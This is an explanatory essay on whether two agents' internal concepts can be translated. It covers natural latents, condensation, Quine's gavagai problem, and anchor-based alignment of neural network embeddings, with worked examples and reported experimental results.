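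Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from any sizeable chunk, and given the temperature, the detailed states of chunks that are far apart are nearly independent. They also expect natural latents wherever a process scrambles some features of a system and conserves others. For instance, a bus's position this morning barely helps predict its position next Tuesday, but the number painted on its side will be the same, so the number is approximately a natural latent between the two sightings.

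Under the three premises, Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use if and only if her latent is natural.

A natural latent always translates because each value of Bob's latent leaves exactly one possible value for Alice's. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal Alice's latent, which must therefore be independent of itself, and this is possible only if it is constant once Bob's value is fixed. In the bus example, if some value of Bob's latent left a 50% chance that the bus is late, independence would give a probability of 1/4 to the Market screen showing "late" while the Corner screen shows "on time", but both agents agree that this never happens.

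The other direction relies on Bob's freedom to choose. He may use $X_1$ as his latent, as we saw, and if Alice's latent is a function of whatever he uses, it must be a function of $X_1$. He may equally well use $X_2$, so it must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Being a function of each part is what redundancy means, and mediation was already a premise, so Alice's latent is natural. (Mediation can't be dropped here. A constant is a function of anything Bob might use, but it tells nobody anything.)

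If Alice's latent is $Z$, it can be translated from any of Bob's options, including $Z$, $X_1$, $X_2$ and the full list $(Z,A,B)$. If her latent is $(Z,A)$ and Bob uses $X_2$, he can recover $Z$ but has no information about $A$, the other of her two bits.

The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Alice has $Z$ and Bob has $(Z,A)$, for example, her state doesn't determine his. When both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the agents differ only in how they label the values. The guarantee also implies that a natural latent $Z$ is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant latent, since it contains every other redundant latent.

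### When the conditions hold only roughly

Conditions like these rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the two parts still share once Bob's latent is known, and the redundancy errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing $X_1$ alone or $X_2$ alone. All are in bits, and they simply add:

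$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\ \le\ \epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2 .$$

In the worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a mediator, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

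Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave as an exercise the proof of a 0.058-bit bound, which follows directly from the formula above because the other two errors are zero. A normal approximation gives a true value of about 0.04 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight.

Carol's median isn't a natural latent, though, because it mediates badly. By the same approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and knowing the median of the first removes only about 0.9 of them. The median still translates because the first half of the proof requires only redundancy on the receiving side.

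Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be natural in the similar case of a die, and they recommend splitting the rolls into two large batches because a single roll reveals little about the bias. But under their strict definition, whether the coin's bias is natural depends on how we round it. No finite batch determines a real number exactly, so suppose that Carol records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the bias falls in. A batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about this band, and two batches still share about one bit of information once the band is known. Narrower bands reduce the information still shared but increase the uncertainty about the band, while longer batches with the same bands do the opposite. With more flips, the number of bits that translate well can grow while both errors stay about the same size, so the errors become smaller in proportion.

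### How often natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only when the parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. In the small case, the constraint is that the screens must show the same thing.

Statistical association is usually looser than that. Suppose that we remove the screens and that the queues at the two stops match on 90% of days. The queues share 0.53 bits of information, but no non-constant feature of one is certain to equal a feature of the other, so the only redundant latent is an empty one, which doesn't mediate. If Alice uses the Market queue as her latent and Bob uses the Corner queue, his latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about hers. This equals the formula's upper bound, so no proof could give a better guarantee for these two latents.

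They reply that agents who want to communicate can look for the parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and attach words to those latents. This seems sensible. Human languages seem to have many words for things that show up in lots of places at once, such as colours and species, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have candidate meanings in mind. But people also care about things that no two observations reveal. Someone who hopes that a vanished friend is living happily cares about a latent that isn't redundant over anything they will ever see, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

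The choice of parts also matters. If Bob groups the two screens into one part and the two queues into the other, the parts are independent. An empty latent then mediates between them, and nobody can recover $Z$ from it. The premise requires only one division that both agents accept. For two observers of ordinary objects, "here and there" or "now and later" will often work. It is harder to be confident that a person and a machine with quite different kinds of input share such a division.

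### Nearly equal predictions

The error formula covers latents that mediate imperfectly or aren't quite redundant, but it doesn't cover agents whose predictions differ. An earlier post from the same line of work, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that no similar formula can cover such agents.

Suppose a channel takes in a message of a million random bits, $X_1$, and outputs another million, $X_2$. Alice is almost certain that the channel is broken and $X_2$ is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it works and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is then about 50 bits in either direction.

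For Alice, an empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, because she thinks the input and output have almost nothing in common. For Bob, the message is natural to about the same precision. So two agents whose predictions differ by 50 bits have nearly exact natural latents that differ by a million bits. In a bigger channel, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially relative to the divergence between the predictions.

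Fifty bits is a large disagreement, even though it is small compared with a million, because each agent would bet against the other at odds of about $10^{15}$ to one. Looking once at both ends of the channel would settle it, since Alice would change her mind if the strings matched and Bob would if they didn't. One reader of the post doubts that the behaviour is a defect. A neuroscientist who reads about one decisive experiment may rightly reorganise her whole picture of the brain, even though the paper contains very little information compared with the brain. On this view, Alice and Bob live in different worlds as far as either can tell, and the mistake is to use the divergence to measure how similar two agents are. The post concedes that the divergence may be the wrong measure, but argues for keeping it because it fits the rest of information theory.

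Another response is to restrict which natural latent an agent uses. The post describes a recipe that works for any distribution. The agent redraws each part at random from its distribution given the others and uses the redrawn values as the latent. With this recipe, Alice's latent is nearly always random noise, with a tiny chance of containing the real message, and Bob's is nearly always the message, with a tiny chance of being noise. They still disagree completely about which values are likely, but they agree, to within about 100 bits on average, about what any given value would reveal about the channel. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind. The bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, and the post calls it mediocre.

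Alice's and Bob's predictions are also mixtures of the same two hypotheses with different weights, and *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers such mixtures. If a latent is natural under a mixture and stays natural as the weights change, then it is natural under each hypothesis separately, up to a bound on the errors. One reader illustrates this with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If some set of "market factors" remains natural however the firm weights the models, then those factors must be natural under each model. If one of the models produced random prices, the factors would not remain natural under every weighting.

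Neither of the latents in the channel example passes this test. The empty latent's mediation error rises to a million bits as the weight shifts towards a working channel, and the message's redundancy error rises to the same level as the weight shifts the other way. Another latent does much better. It records the message if the input and output match, and otherwise records only "no match". Someone who sees one end of the channel is then uncertain only about whether the other end matches. That uncertainty is at most one bit at any weights, and far less than a billionth of a bit for Alice and Bob. So a latent that suits both agents exists, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will choose it. Another reader suggests that realistic agents would do something like this anyway, by keeping a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and weighing the hypotheses.

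### Latents that share more than the data

The phrase "a function of Bob's latent" also relies on an assumption about how Alice's and Bob's latents are jointly distributed. Neither agent's model gives a joint distribution, because neither has a variable for the other agent's latent. The obvious way to get one is to assume that the latents are related only through the data and that any further randomness is private to each agent. Real agents can break this assumption. For example, two siblings share a good deal besides what they are both looking at, as do two networks that started from the same random numbers.

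For natural latents in the strict sense, the assumption does not matter. An exact natural latent is a function of $X_1$, so Bob's model already determines how that latent varies with his own. In the approximate case, each redundancy error limits how much Alice's latent can depend on anything outside the relevant part, however the agents are connected.

The assumption does matter under a looser definition, in which a latent counts as redundant if each part alone is as informative about it as both parts together. Suppose Alice's latent consists of $Z$ and the result of a private coin toss. Neither stop carries any information about the coin, so this latent passes the looser test. Bob can recover $Z$, but he can recover the coin's result only if he saw it land. The redrawn latents in the channel example contain such private randomness, so the post compares what their values reveal about the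 data rather than checking whether they match.

### A guarantee against every possible Bob

Translation of Alice's latent is guaranteed only if it works for every Bob the premises allow, including the least helpful one, whose latent is just the view from the other bus stop. Most real partners are more helpful. If Alice and Bob both happen to use $(Z,A)$, translation is perfect even though $(Z,A)$ isn't natural. So the absence of a natural latent doesn't imply that two particular agents will fail to understand each other.

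Wentworth and Lorell open their paper with evidence that agents' concepts often converge in practice, and they suggest that natural latents may be part of the reason. For example, people understand one another's words, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. An agent that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending the smallest mediator, and an agent that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking whatever is redundant across many inputs. When a natural latent exists, it solves both problems. Wentworth and Lorell offer this argument as intuition, without a proof. An agent with plenty of memory and reliable inputs would face neither problem.

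They also see a use for the theorem in science. A physicist can't know what theory will succeed hers, but if her theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and she describes them with natural latents, any later theory whose own latents explain how the parts are related will contain hers. They have in mind cases like the relation between Newtonian gravity and general relativity. The first premise is hard to meet here, because scientists usually replace a theory after it has made wrong predictions, which is the situation the tiny-mixtures problem concerns.

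Even when a natural latent exists, we still have to find the function. The proof gives a rough method, which is to take a value of Bob's latent, use his model to generate an example of $X_1$ that goes with it, and apply $f_1$. If Bob's latent implies that the line is late, every Market scene his model generates will have a screen showing that it is late. This method requires knowing which of Bob's internal variables is the latent and how to generate observations from it. With a trained network, we usually know neither. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still need to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

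### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a useful model of the world has many, some much broader in scope than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with a system of latents. It starts from a list of given variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that both agents recognise. Each latent is a stored description $Y_J$, whose label $J$ lists the given variables it helps to determine. The descriptions whose labels include $i$ must together be enough to reconstruct $X_i$.

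To answer a question about some set $S$ of the given variables, we read every description whose label mentions any of them. The aim is to keep this reading short for every possible question. Since we always read the broader descriptions along with the narrower ones, a narrow description only needs to store what the broader ones leave open. The cost of a question is therefore

$$\chi(S)=\sum_{J\cap S\neq\varnothing}H\big(Y_J\mid Y_K \text{ for all } K\supsetneq J\big),$$

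and it can never be less than $H(X_S)$, the entropy of the answer. When the cost equals that minimum for every $S$, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit, and each word adds one more. The table gives the number of bits needed to answer several questions under different ways of storing the words. The single-block case is added here and is not one of Kirchner's examples.

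| What is stored | Word 1 | Words 2 and 3 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full, under its own label | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in a single block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic under all three words, plus one bit for each | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic under words 2 and 3 only, with word 1 in full | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Entropy of the answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If each word is stored in full, we read the topic more than once whenever a question concerns more than one word. The single block has the shortest possible total length, but we have to read all of it to learn one word. Only the third arrangement lets us read the minimum for every question, and a person would probably think of it first. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls this property local relevance, meaning that typical questions need only a small part of what is stored. Ordinary compression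 packs the information together and need not preserve local relevance.

### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem, concerns two agents who have each condensed the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, then for any label $J$, the descriptions stored under $J$ and all broader labels in one condensation determine the corresponding descriptions in the other, and vice versa. Individual descriptions don't have to match. Under word 1, one agent might record whether the word belongs to the pair "cat" and "hammer", while the other records whether it belongs to the pair "cat" and "saw". Neither record determines the other, but each record combined with the topic identifies the same word.

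The reason is close to the argument for natural latents. A perfect condensation uses only $H(X_i)$ bits to answer a question about $X_i$ alone, so it can't include anything there that $X_i$ doesn't reveal. Every description must therefore be readable from each given variable on its label, which is redundancy again. Alice's topic is readable from word 1 alone and from word 2 alone, and in Bob's perfect condensation those words are independent given everything he stores under both. Her topic is therefore a function of what he stores under both. The same argument applied to words 1 and 3 makes it a function of what he stores under those two. Given what he stores under all three words, the rest of these two collections are independent of each other, so by the same argument her topic is a function of what he stores under all three.

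Perfect condensations are rare. The general version, Theorem 6.8, bounds the uncertainty about a group of Alice's latents given a suitably chosen group of Bob's. The bound is the sum of two kinds of error: how far the given variables fail to reveal the latents, and how much dependence remains between groups of latents once we know the latents they share. Bob's group usually has to be a little broader than Alice's, because some of the information she stores under one label may be stored under a neighbouring label in his system.

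This inequality has so many terms that it is hard to use, and in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) Eisenstat looks for simpler conditions under which it gives a clear answer. His main candidate, "almost perfect condensation", requires that there aren't too many latents, that groups of latents are nearly independent given their overlap, and that any sufficiently large sample of the variables on a latent's label nearly determines the latent, so a single observation no longer has to reveal everything above it.

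His example uses biased dice drawn from a bag. Each observation is the sum of two rolls from two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. We can learn little about either die from one sum, but we can work out the biases from many. The biases form an almost perfect condensation if the dice are spread evenly enough over the observations, though no bias would qualify under the strict form of redundancy.

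How well the agents' latents match then depends on whether each agent's labels are well separated, meaning that any two differ by more than a few variables. (Labels with only one variable are exempt.) If both agents' labels are well separated, their latents pair off one to one, with each nearly determining its partner. If only one agent's labels are, each of that agent's latents corresponds to a group of the other's. If neither agent's labels are, a small set of one agent's latents still determines each latent of the other. Eisenstat says he can prove theorems of this kind, but would like to know how widely they apply and to have less artificial examples.

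Eisenstat expects difficulty where the world has no clear gaps between scales. For example, one latent might record the position of a tree and another the shape of a branch. If the label for the tree covers only a little more of the scene than the label for the branch, the two latents are hard to separate. A random walk is a simpler case. One agent can summarise a long walk by recording where it was halfway, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another agent cuts the walk at different points. No latent in one scheme has an exact partner in the other, but a few of one agent's recorded positions are enough to estimate each of the other's with fair confidence. Eisenstat asks whether few-to-one matching is the best we can hope for here. If much of the world is like this, and even good condensers match only roughly, an alignment map will often have to combine several of the sender's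 latents to obtain one of the receiver's.

### How the two theories compare

Both theories start from variables that the agents already recognise and predict alike, and both rely on latents that we can read back from the data. For two given variables, they nearly coincide. In a perfect condensation of the two bus stops, the description stored under both is $Z$, or a relabelling of it, which is the natural latent. Conversely, if we have an exact natural latent, we can store it under all the given variables and then store each variable's remaining detail under its own label. By mediation and redundancy, the cost of any question is then

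$$H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in S}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)=H(X_S),$$

so the condensation is perfect.

With three or more variables, condensation covers more cases than natural latents do. Suppose words 1 and 2 in Kirchner's example also share a language, English or French, which doesn't affect word 3. The topic is still redundant over all three words, but it no longer makes them independent, so the three together have no exact natural latent. A condensation can store the language under a label shared by words 1 and 2. But both theories fail on some distributions. Take three bits such that any two are independent coin tosses and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. No two of these bits share information, so nothing can be stored usefully under a shared label, but storing all three separately takes 3 bits when their joint entropy is 2.

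The bigger difference is in what each theorem assumes about Bob. For natural latents, only Alice has to choose well, and Bob can use any mediator, however wasteful. Condensation requires both agents to organise their descriptions well. If Bob stores the whole of $X_2=(Z,B)$ under both stops and $A$ under the Market, he has to read 3 bits instead of 2 to answer a question about the Market alone, because he also reads about the Corner queue. This is the same Bob who made Alice lose $A$, and his bad score here excludes him from the exact theorem. With the stronger assumption, the conclusion covers the whole system of latents, including local details such as $A$, whereas the natural-latent theorem guarantees only what both stops reveal.

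Which assumption is more realistic depends on the agents. A person or a network that answers many different questions has some reason to keep its knowledge organised, but nobody has shown that either comes close enough to a perfect condensation for the theorem to guarantee much. Condensation also ignores the effort of working out an answer from the descriptions. A real agent may accept a longer description because it is easier to use.

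Kirchner has tested the score, but not yet the theorem, on features from trained networks. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the best possible saving. On the openings of children's stories, they scored higher than the principal components, which scored higher than random directions.

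The methods ranked differently on a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to recognise that a word from earlier in the text had come up again. The shared concept here is which of 50 words was repeated, which takes 5.6 bits to specify, and each method could use four yes-or-no features to describe it. The sparse autoencoder's four features picked out individual words, such as "gym" and "pen", and together captured only about 0.6 bits. The principal components split the 50 words more broadly and captured more. So the score depends on whether a method's features have the same form as the concept, and a poor score may be due to the extraction method instead of the network.

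It also depends on the choice of given variables. Kirchner used positions in the text as the given variables, and no method saved more than about a tenth of a bit on random web passages. Those passages presumably contain shared concepts, but the concepts don't stay at fixed positions such as the third or eighth word.

A direct test of the objectivity theorem would check whether two high-scoring representations contain the same concepts under the same labels. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the features they learn, but had not done so when the post appeared.

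## What shared observations settle, and what they leave open

If two agents make the same predictions, they must agree about natural latents. For the rest of their models, several maps may fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone tried to translate between neural networks.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests this by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?", and the speaker agrees when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. But every rabbit in view also presents an undetached part of a rabbit and a momentary stage in a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" meant either of those, the speaker would agree on exactly the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone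 who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A speaker who means "rabbit" should say yes, and one who means "rabbit part" should say no. But to ask the question, she first has to translate the speaker's word for "same". A rival linguist can keep "rabbit part" as his translation of gavagai if he also translates that word as "belongs to the same animal as", because a yes then fits his version too.

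Quine accepted that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but he insisted that this choice has no objective basis (*Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). He thought that only people's dispositions to speak could settle whether two expressions mean the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* applies the same conclusion to words like "tree" and "rock".

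### A corridor with two identical ends

A small example shows how different translations can fit the same observations. A robot moves along a corridor with five locations. Each minute it steps left or right with equal probability, or stays put if a wall blocks the step. Its camera shows a wall when the robot is at either end and bare floor when it is in between, and the two walls look alike. Alice and Bob each have a correct model of all this, with the locations numbered from 1 to 5.

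The identity map, which sends each of Alice's locations to the one with the same number in Bob's model, passes both the observation test and the commuting test. So does the mirror map, which sends location $i$ to $6-i$. For example, suppose the robot is at location 2. If we translate first, we get 4, and Bob's model then predicts 3 or 5. If we predict first, we get 1 or 3, which translate to 5 or 3. Since both maps pass both tests, both preserve every later prediction too, and Alice and Bob could compare predictions forever without learning which map is right. (The only other maps that pass are blends of these two, such as one that translates 2 as "2 or 4, with equal probability".)

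A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves all of a model's tables unchanged. If the sender's model has one, applying it before any correct map gives another map that preserves every prediction.

With a lamp at location 1, where the camera can see it, the mirror map fails the observation test because it sends the lit end to a dark one. The lamp also determines how the locations it doesn't light must be mapped. A map that kept the ends in place but swapped 2 and 4 would match what the camera shows now but fail the commuting test, because the robot can reach the lamp in one step from 2 but not from 4.

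An asymmetry in the robot's movement would rule out the mirror map, just as a lamp would. If the robot stepped right with probability 2/3, it would stay at the right-hand wall more often than at the left-hand one, and the lengths of its stays would show which wall was which. Letting Alice and Bob steer the robot would also help, if they agree on which command is "left". If someone can swap "left" and "right" along with the locations, the mirror map fits again, just as Quine's rival kept "rabbit part" by changing the translation of "same".

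Quine's linguist has only the speaker's behaviour to go on, but someone comparing two networks can read the internal states of both, which gives a kind of evidence that predictions don't provide. Suppose we know that Alice's state was 2 when Bob's was 4. This pair is an anchor, meaning two states, one from each agent, that respond to the same observation. It rules out the identity map. An anchor at location 3 wouldn't distinguish the two maps, because both leave 3 unchanged. Anchors settle which of Bob's states goes with which of Alice's, but not what either state refers to, so Quine's problem about reference remains.

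### How many anchors a map needs

For embeddings, the number of anchors needed depends on the kind of map we allow. A linear map between spaces of $d$ dimensions has $d^2$ weights, and each anchor provides $d$ equations. We therefore need $d$ anchors whose sender states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift, has $d$ more unknowns and needs $d+1$ anchors. Their sender states must not all lie on one line when $d=2$, on one plane when $d=3$, and so on.

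In the plane, an anchor that pairs (1, 0) with (0, 1) fits both the quarter turn $(x,y)\to(-y,x)$ and the reflection $(x,y)\to(y,x)$. A second anchor at (0, 1) distinguishes them, because the quarter turn sends this state to (−1, 0) and the reflection sends it to (1, 0). A second anchor at (2, 0) would not help, since both maps send that state to (0, 2).

If we allow shifts, two anchors are no longer enough. Suppose the anchor at (0, 1) fits the quarter turn. The map $(x,y)\to(-y,\,1-y)$ also fits both anchors, although its output doesn't depend on $x$. A third anchor at the origin that fits the quarter turn rules this map out, because the quarter turn leaves (0, 0) where it is and this map sends it to (0, 1). If we allowed every function, no finite number of anchors would be enough, since a function can match all the anchors and take any values elsewhere.

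With noisy measurements, the anchors also need to be well spread out. Suppose the true map is the quarter turn and the sender's states are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are independent but point in nearly the same direction. The second should go to (−0.1, 1), but we measure (−0.05, 1). To find where (0, 1) goes, we subtract the first anchor from the second and multiply by ten, which gives (−0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0). The same error in an anchor at (0, 1) would have given (−0.95, 0). In practice, people collect many more than $d$ anchors and use least squares, which finds the map with the smallest total squared error. The extra anchors average out the noise, and people can hold some back to test the map. Exactly $d$ independent anchors can't test it, because some linear map always fits them perfectly.

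More data doesn't help if the anchors cover only part of the world. If every sender state in the anchors lies on the $x$ axis, the anchors don't determine where (0, 1) should go. Ridge regression, a common variant of least squares that penalises large weights, will send it to (0, 0). If the second coordinate recorded whether it was night, and all the anchors came from daytime, the map would drop the difference between day and night. It would still pass a test on held-back anchors, because those came from daytime as well.

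### Describing a state by its anchors

Anchors can also serve as a shared coordinate system, so that nobody has to fit a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each embedding $x$ with a list of its similarities to the anchors $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_m)\big).$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the two anchors. In a network whose space is rotated by a quarter turn, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the state is at (−4, 3), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Each network's cosines can be computed from its own embeddings.

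The method assumes that two trainings of a network differ by a change that preserves angles, such as a rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling. A shift does not preserve angles, and moving every vector in the example by (1, 0) changes the list to about (0.71, 1). The list also leaves out length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same description.

Moschella and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on the relative representations from one network, then applying it to those from another network without further training. They call this "zero-shot", but the method still needs matched data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) restates the method and explains that a correspondence between data in the two spaces makes the alignment possible.

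In one experiment, a classifier trained on English product reviews to tell good ratings from bad scored 90 out of 100 on English reviews. On reviews in other languages, each processed by a separate network for that language, it scored 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese. With ordinary embeddings, it scored between 44 and 54 on these languages, about as well as guessing. The anchors for these results were translated reviews. When the researchers used matching sentences from Wikipedia instead, the scores fell to 79 for Spanish and 70 for French but stayed at 66 for Japanese. So anchors from a different kind of text can still work, though scores may be lower.

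Finer distinctions transferred less well. On a task with 1,000 image categories, the four image networks scored between 73 and 82 when each used a classifier trained on its own relative representations, and between 31 and 62 when the classifier was trained on another network's.

Later work changed both the anchors and the measure of similarity. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, point out that randomly chosen anchors may duplicate one another, and that transformer embeddings often lie in a narrow cone, where cosines distinguish them poorly. They build each anchor as a weighted average of many matched examples, using the same weights in every network, so that much of the noise in individual examples cancels. They replace the cosine with

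$$s(x,a)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances of its coordinates. Subtracting $\mu$ removes any shift, and dividing by $\Sigma$ removes any stretching. In this form, the score stays the same under every invertible affine map, and it keeps some of the information about length. (The version that they use in practice adjusts $\Sigma$ for numerical stability, which makes this only approximately true.)

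On photographs in 20 categories, a classifier trained on a convolutional network and used with a transformer improved from 71 to 88, compared with 90 using the transformer's own embeddings. Both changes were needed, since learned anchors did little for the cosine and, with random anchors, the new score often did worse than the cosine. The method also needs more matched data than using 300 random anchors does. Performance levelled off at roughly 5 to 15 matched examples per dimension, whereas an exact linear map needs at least about one per dimension.

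### Passing sentences between language models

Svendsen and colleagues also tested whether they could match one language model's internal state for a sentence to another model's state for the same sentence. They used four small models, which were two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and a version of Gemma. The models' embeddings range from 768 to 2,048 numbers, so one model's state can't be copied directly into another. They took each model's state at the last token of a sentence and described it by its similarities to the shared anchors. They then checked whether the nearest description from the other model belonged to the same sentence.

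With random anchors and cosines, this succeeded less than 10% of the time for every pair of models, and usually less than 2%. With the new method, the success rate was between 82% and 96%, depending on the pair and the direction. When GPT-2 was the source and TinyLlama the receiver, for example, it rose from 1.7% to 95.7%. The researchers learned the anchor weights without using the receiving model, but they still needed its states for the matched examples to build its anchors.

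This is a fairly easy kind of communication, because the 3,300 sentences came from templates and the receiver only had to pick the right one from a known list. If a model had to act on an unfamiliar thought from another model, the translation would need to preserve much more. The classification experiments come closer to this, because a component trained on one network makes decisions using the states of another, but it usually chooses among a few dozen categories at most. Engineers have applied the same idea to communication systems. Svendsen and colleagues cite work by Hüttebräucker and others that uses relative representations for "semantic channel equalization", which corrects for a mismatch between a transmitter's representations and a receiver's.

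### World models trained apart

In these experiments, the networks usually saw the same kind of data. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that see the world from different viewpoints also end up with states that a linear map can translate. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network learns to predict the embedding of a hidden part of its input from the visible part. Because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable detail.

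The researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each viewpoint, with no shared weights and no exchange of data. One test used photographs of the same objects from angles 160 degrees apart. Another used frames taken at the same moment by a car's front and rear cameras. After training, they fitted a linear map $W$ from one model's embeddings to the other's on some of the pairs and tested it on others. The embeddings have 384 dimensions, so $W$ has about 147,000 weights, less than 1% of the size of either network.

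The table gives $R^2$ on the held-out pairs, the share of the variation in the receiver's states that the translated states account for.

| Pairs used for fitting and testing | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Objects, 0° and 160° | 0.891 |
| Car, front and rear cameras | 0.852 |
| Car, front and side cameras | 0.838 |
| Objects, with 10% of the pairs mismatched | 0.814 |
| Objects, with 30% of the pairs mismatched | 0.692 |
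| Objects, with patches of the images shuffled | 0.720 |
| Objects, with all pixels shuffled | 0.616 |

$R^2$ understates the harm done by mismatched pairs. A rotation stretches all directions equally, so the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest is 1. For $W$, this ratio was 1.7 with correct pairs, 14 with 10% mismatched and 138 with 30% mismatched. A map this uneven is hard to use in reverse, because undoing it magnifies errors in the directions it nearly flattened. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a map on one set of conditions and tested it under others, where $R^2$ fell from 0.891 to 0.844.

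These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, though they are impressive for two cameras that point in opposite directions. The $R^2$ was still 0.616 with shuffled pixels, so much of the fit doesn't depend on the objects' structure, and 0.891 should be compared with 0.616 rather than with zero. The effect also isn't specific to JEPA, since another training method, MoCo v3, reached 0.987 on the same objects. On the large ImageNet collection, Zhang and colleagues give $R^2$ as 0.873 in one table and 0.489 in another without explaining the difference, and the second table lists two methods with identical scores on all four measures.

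The practical test is the least convincing. A classifier trained on one model's states scored 51.7% on the other's after translation, but 49.6% without it. If the two models used unrelated coordinates, the untranslated classifier should have been guessing. So either the coordinates were already similar, or 49.6% is close to chance and the translated classifier was barely better than guessing. Another use worked better. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new model to match an existing one through $W$, the new model reached 85% accuracy with 28% of the computation needed to train it alone.

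### Why a linear map can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the linear relation by a symmetry of the training objective. If a network predicts embeddings perfectly, we can apply any invertible linear map to all its embeddings, adjust the predictor to match, and the network will still predict perfectly. This is true, but the same argument works for any invertible map, including nonlinear ones. The symmetry therefore explains why two networks may use different coordinates, but not why those coordinates should be linearly related.

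Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a result that does rule out curved maps, for a particular kind of world and a particular training method. The world has $n$ independent latent variables $z$, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. From one view to the next they change according to

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how much persists. The network never sees $z$ directly. It sees observations that an unknown and possibly very nonlinear process produces from $z$. Training pulls the embeddings of successive views together, while a second condition keeps the embeddings as a whole in a standard Gaussian cloud, so that they can't all collapse to one point.

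Under these conditions, the training loss reaches its minimum only when the embedding is $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Each coordinate of the embedding is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Between two views, the linear part has a correlation of $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$, and the cubic part $\rho^3$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Since training rewards high correlation between views, any curvature raises the loss, and the best coordinate is purely linear.

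Suppose that Alice and Bob each train such a network on their own observations of the same latents. Alice's embedding is $Q_Az$ and Bob's is $Q_Bz$, so the alignment map from her states to his is $Q_BQ_A^\top$, another rotation or reflection. The observations have identified the latents up to a rotation or reflection. This is the corridor's problem in many dimensions. Rotating or reflecting a standard Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so nothing in the observations favours one set of axes, and Alice and Bob still need anchors to find the map.

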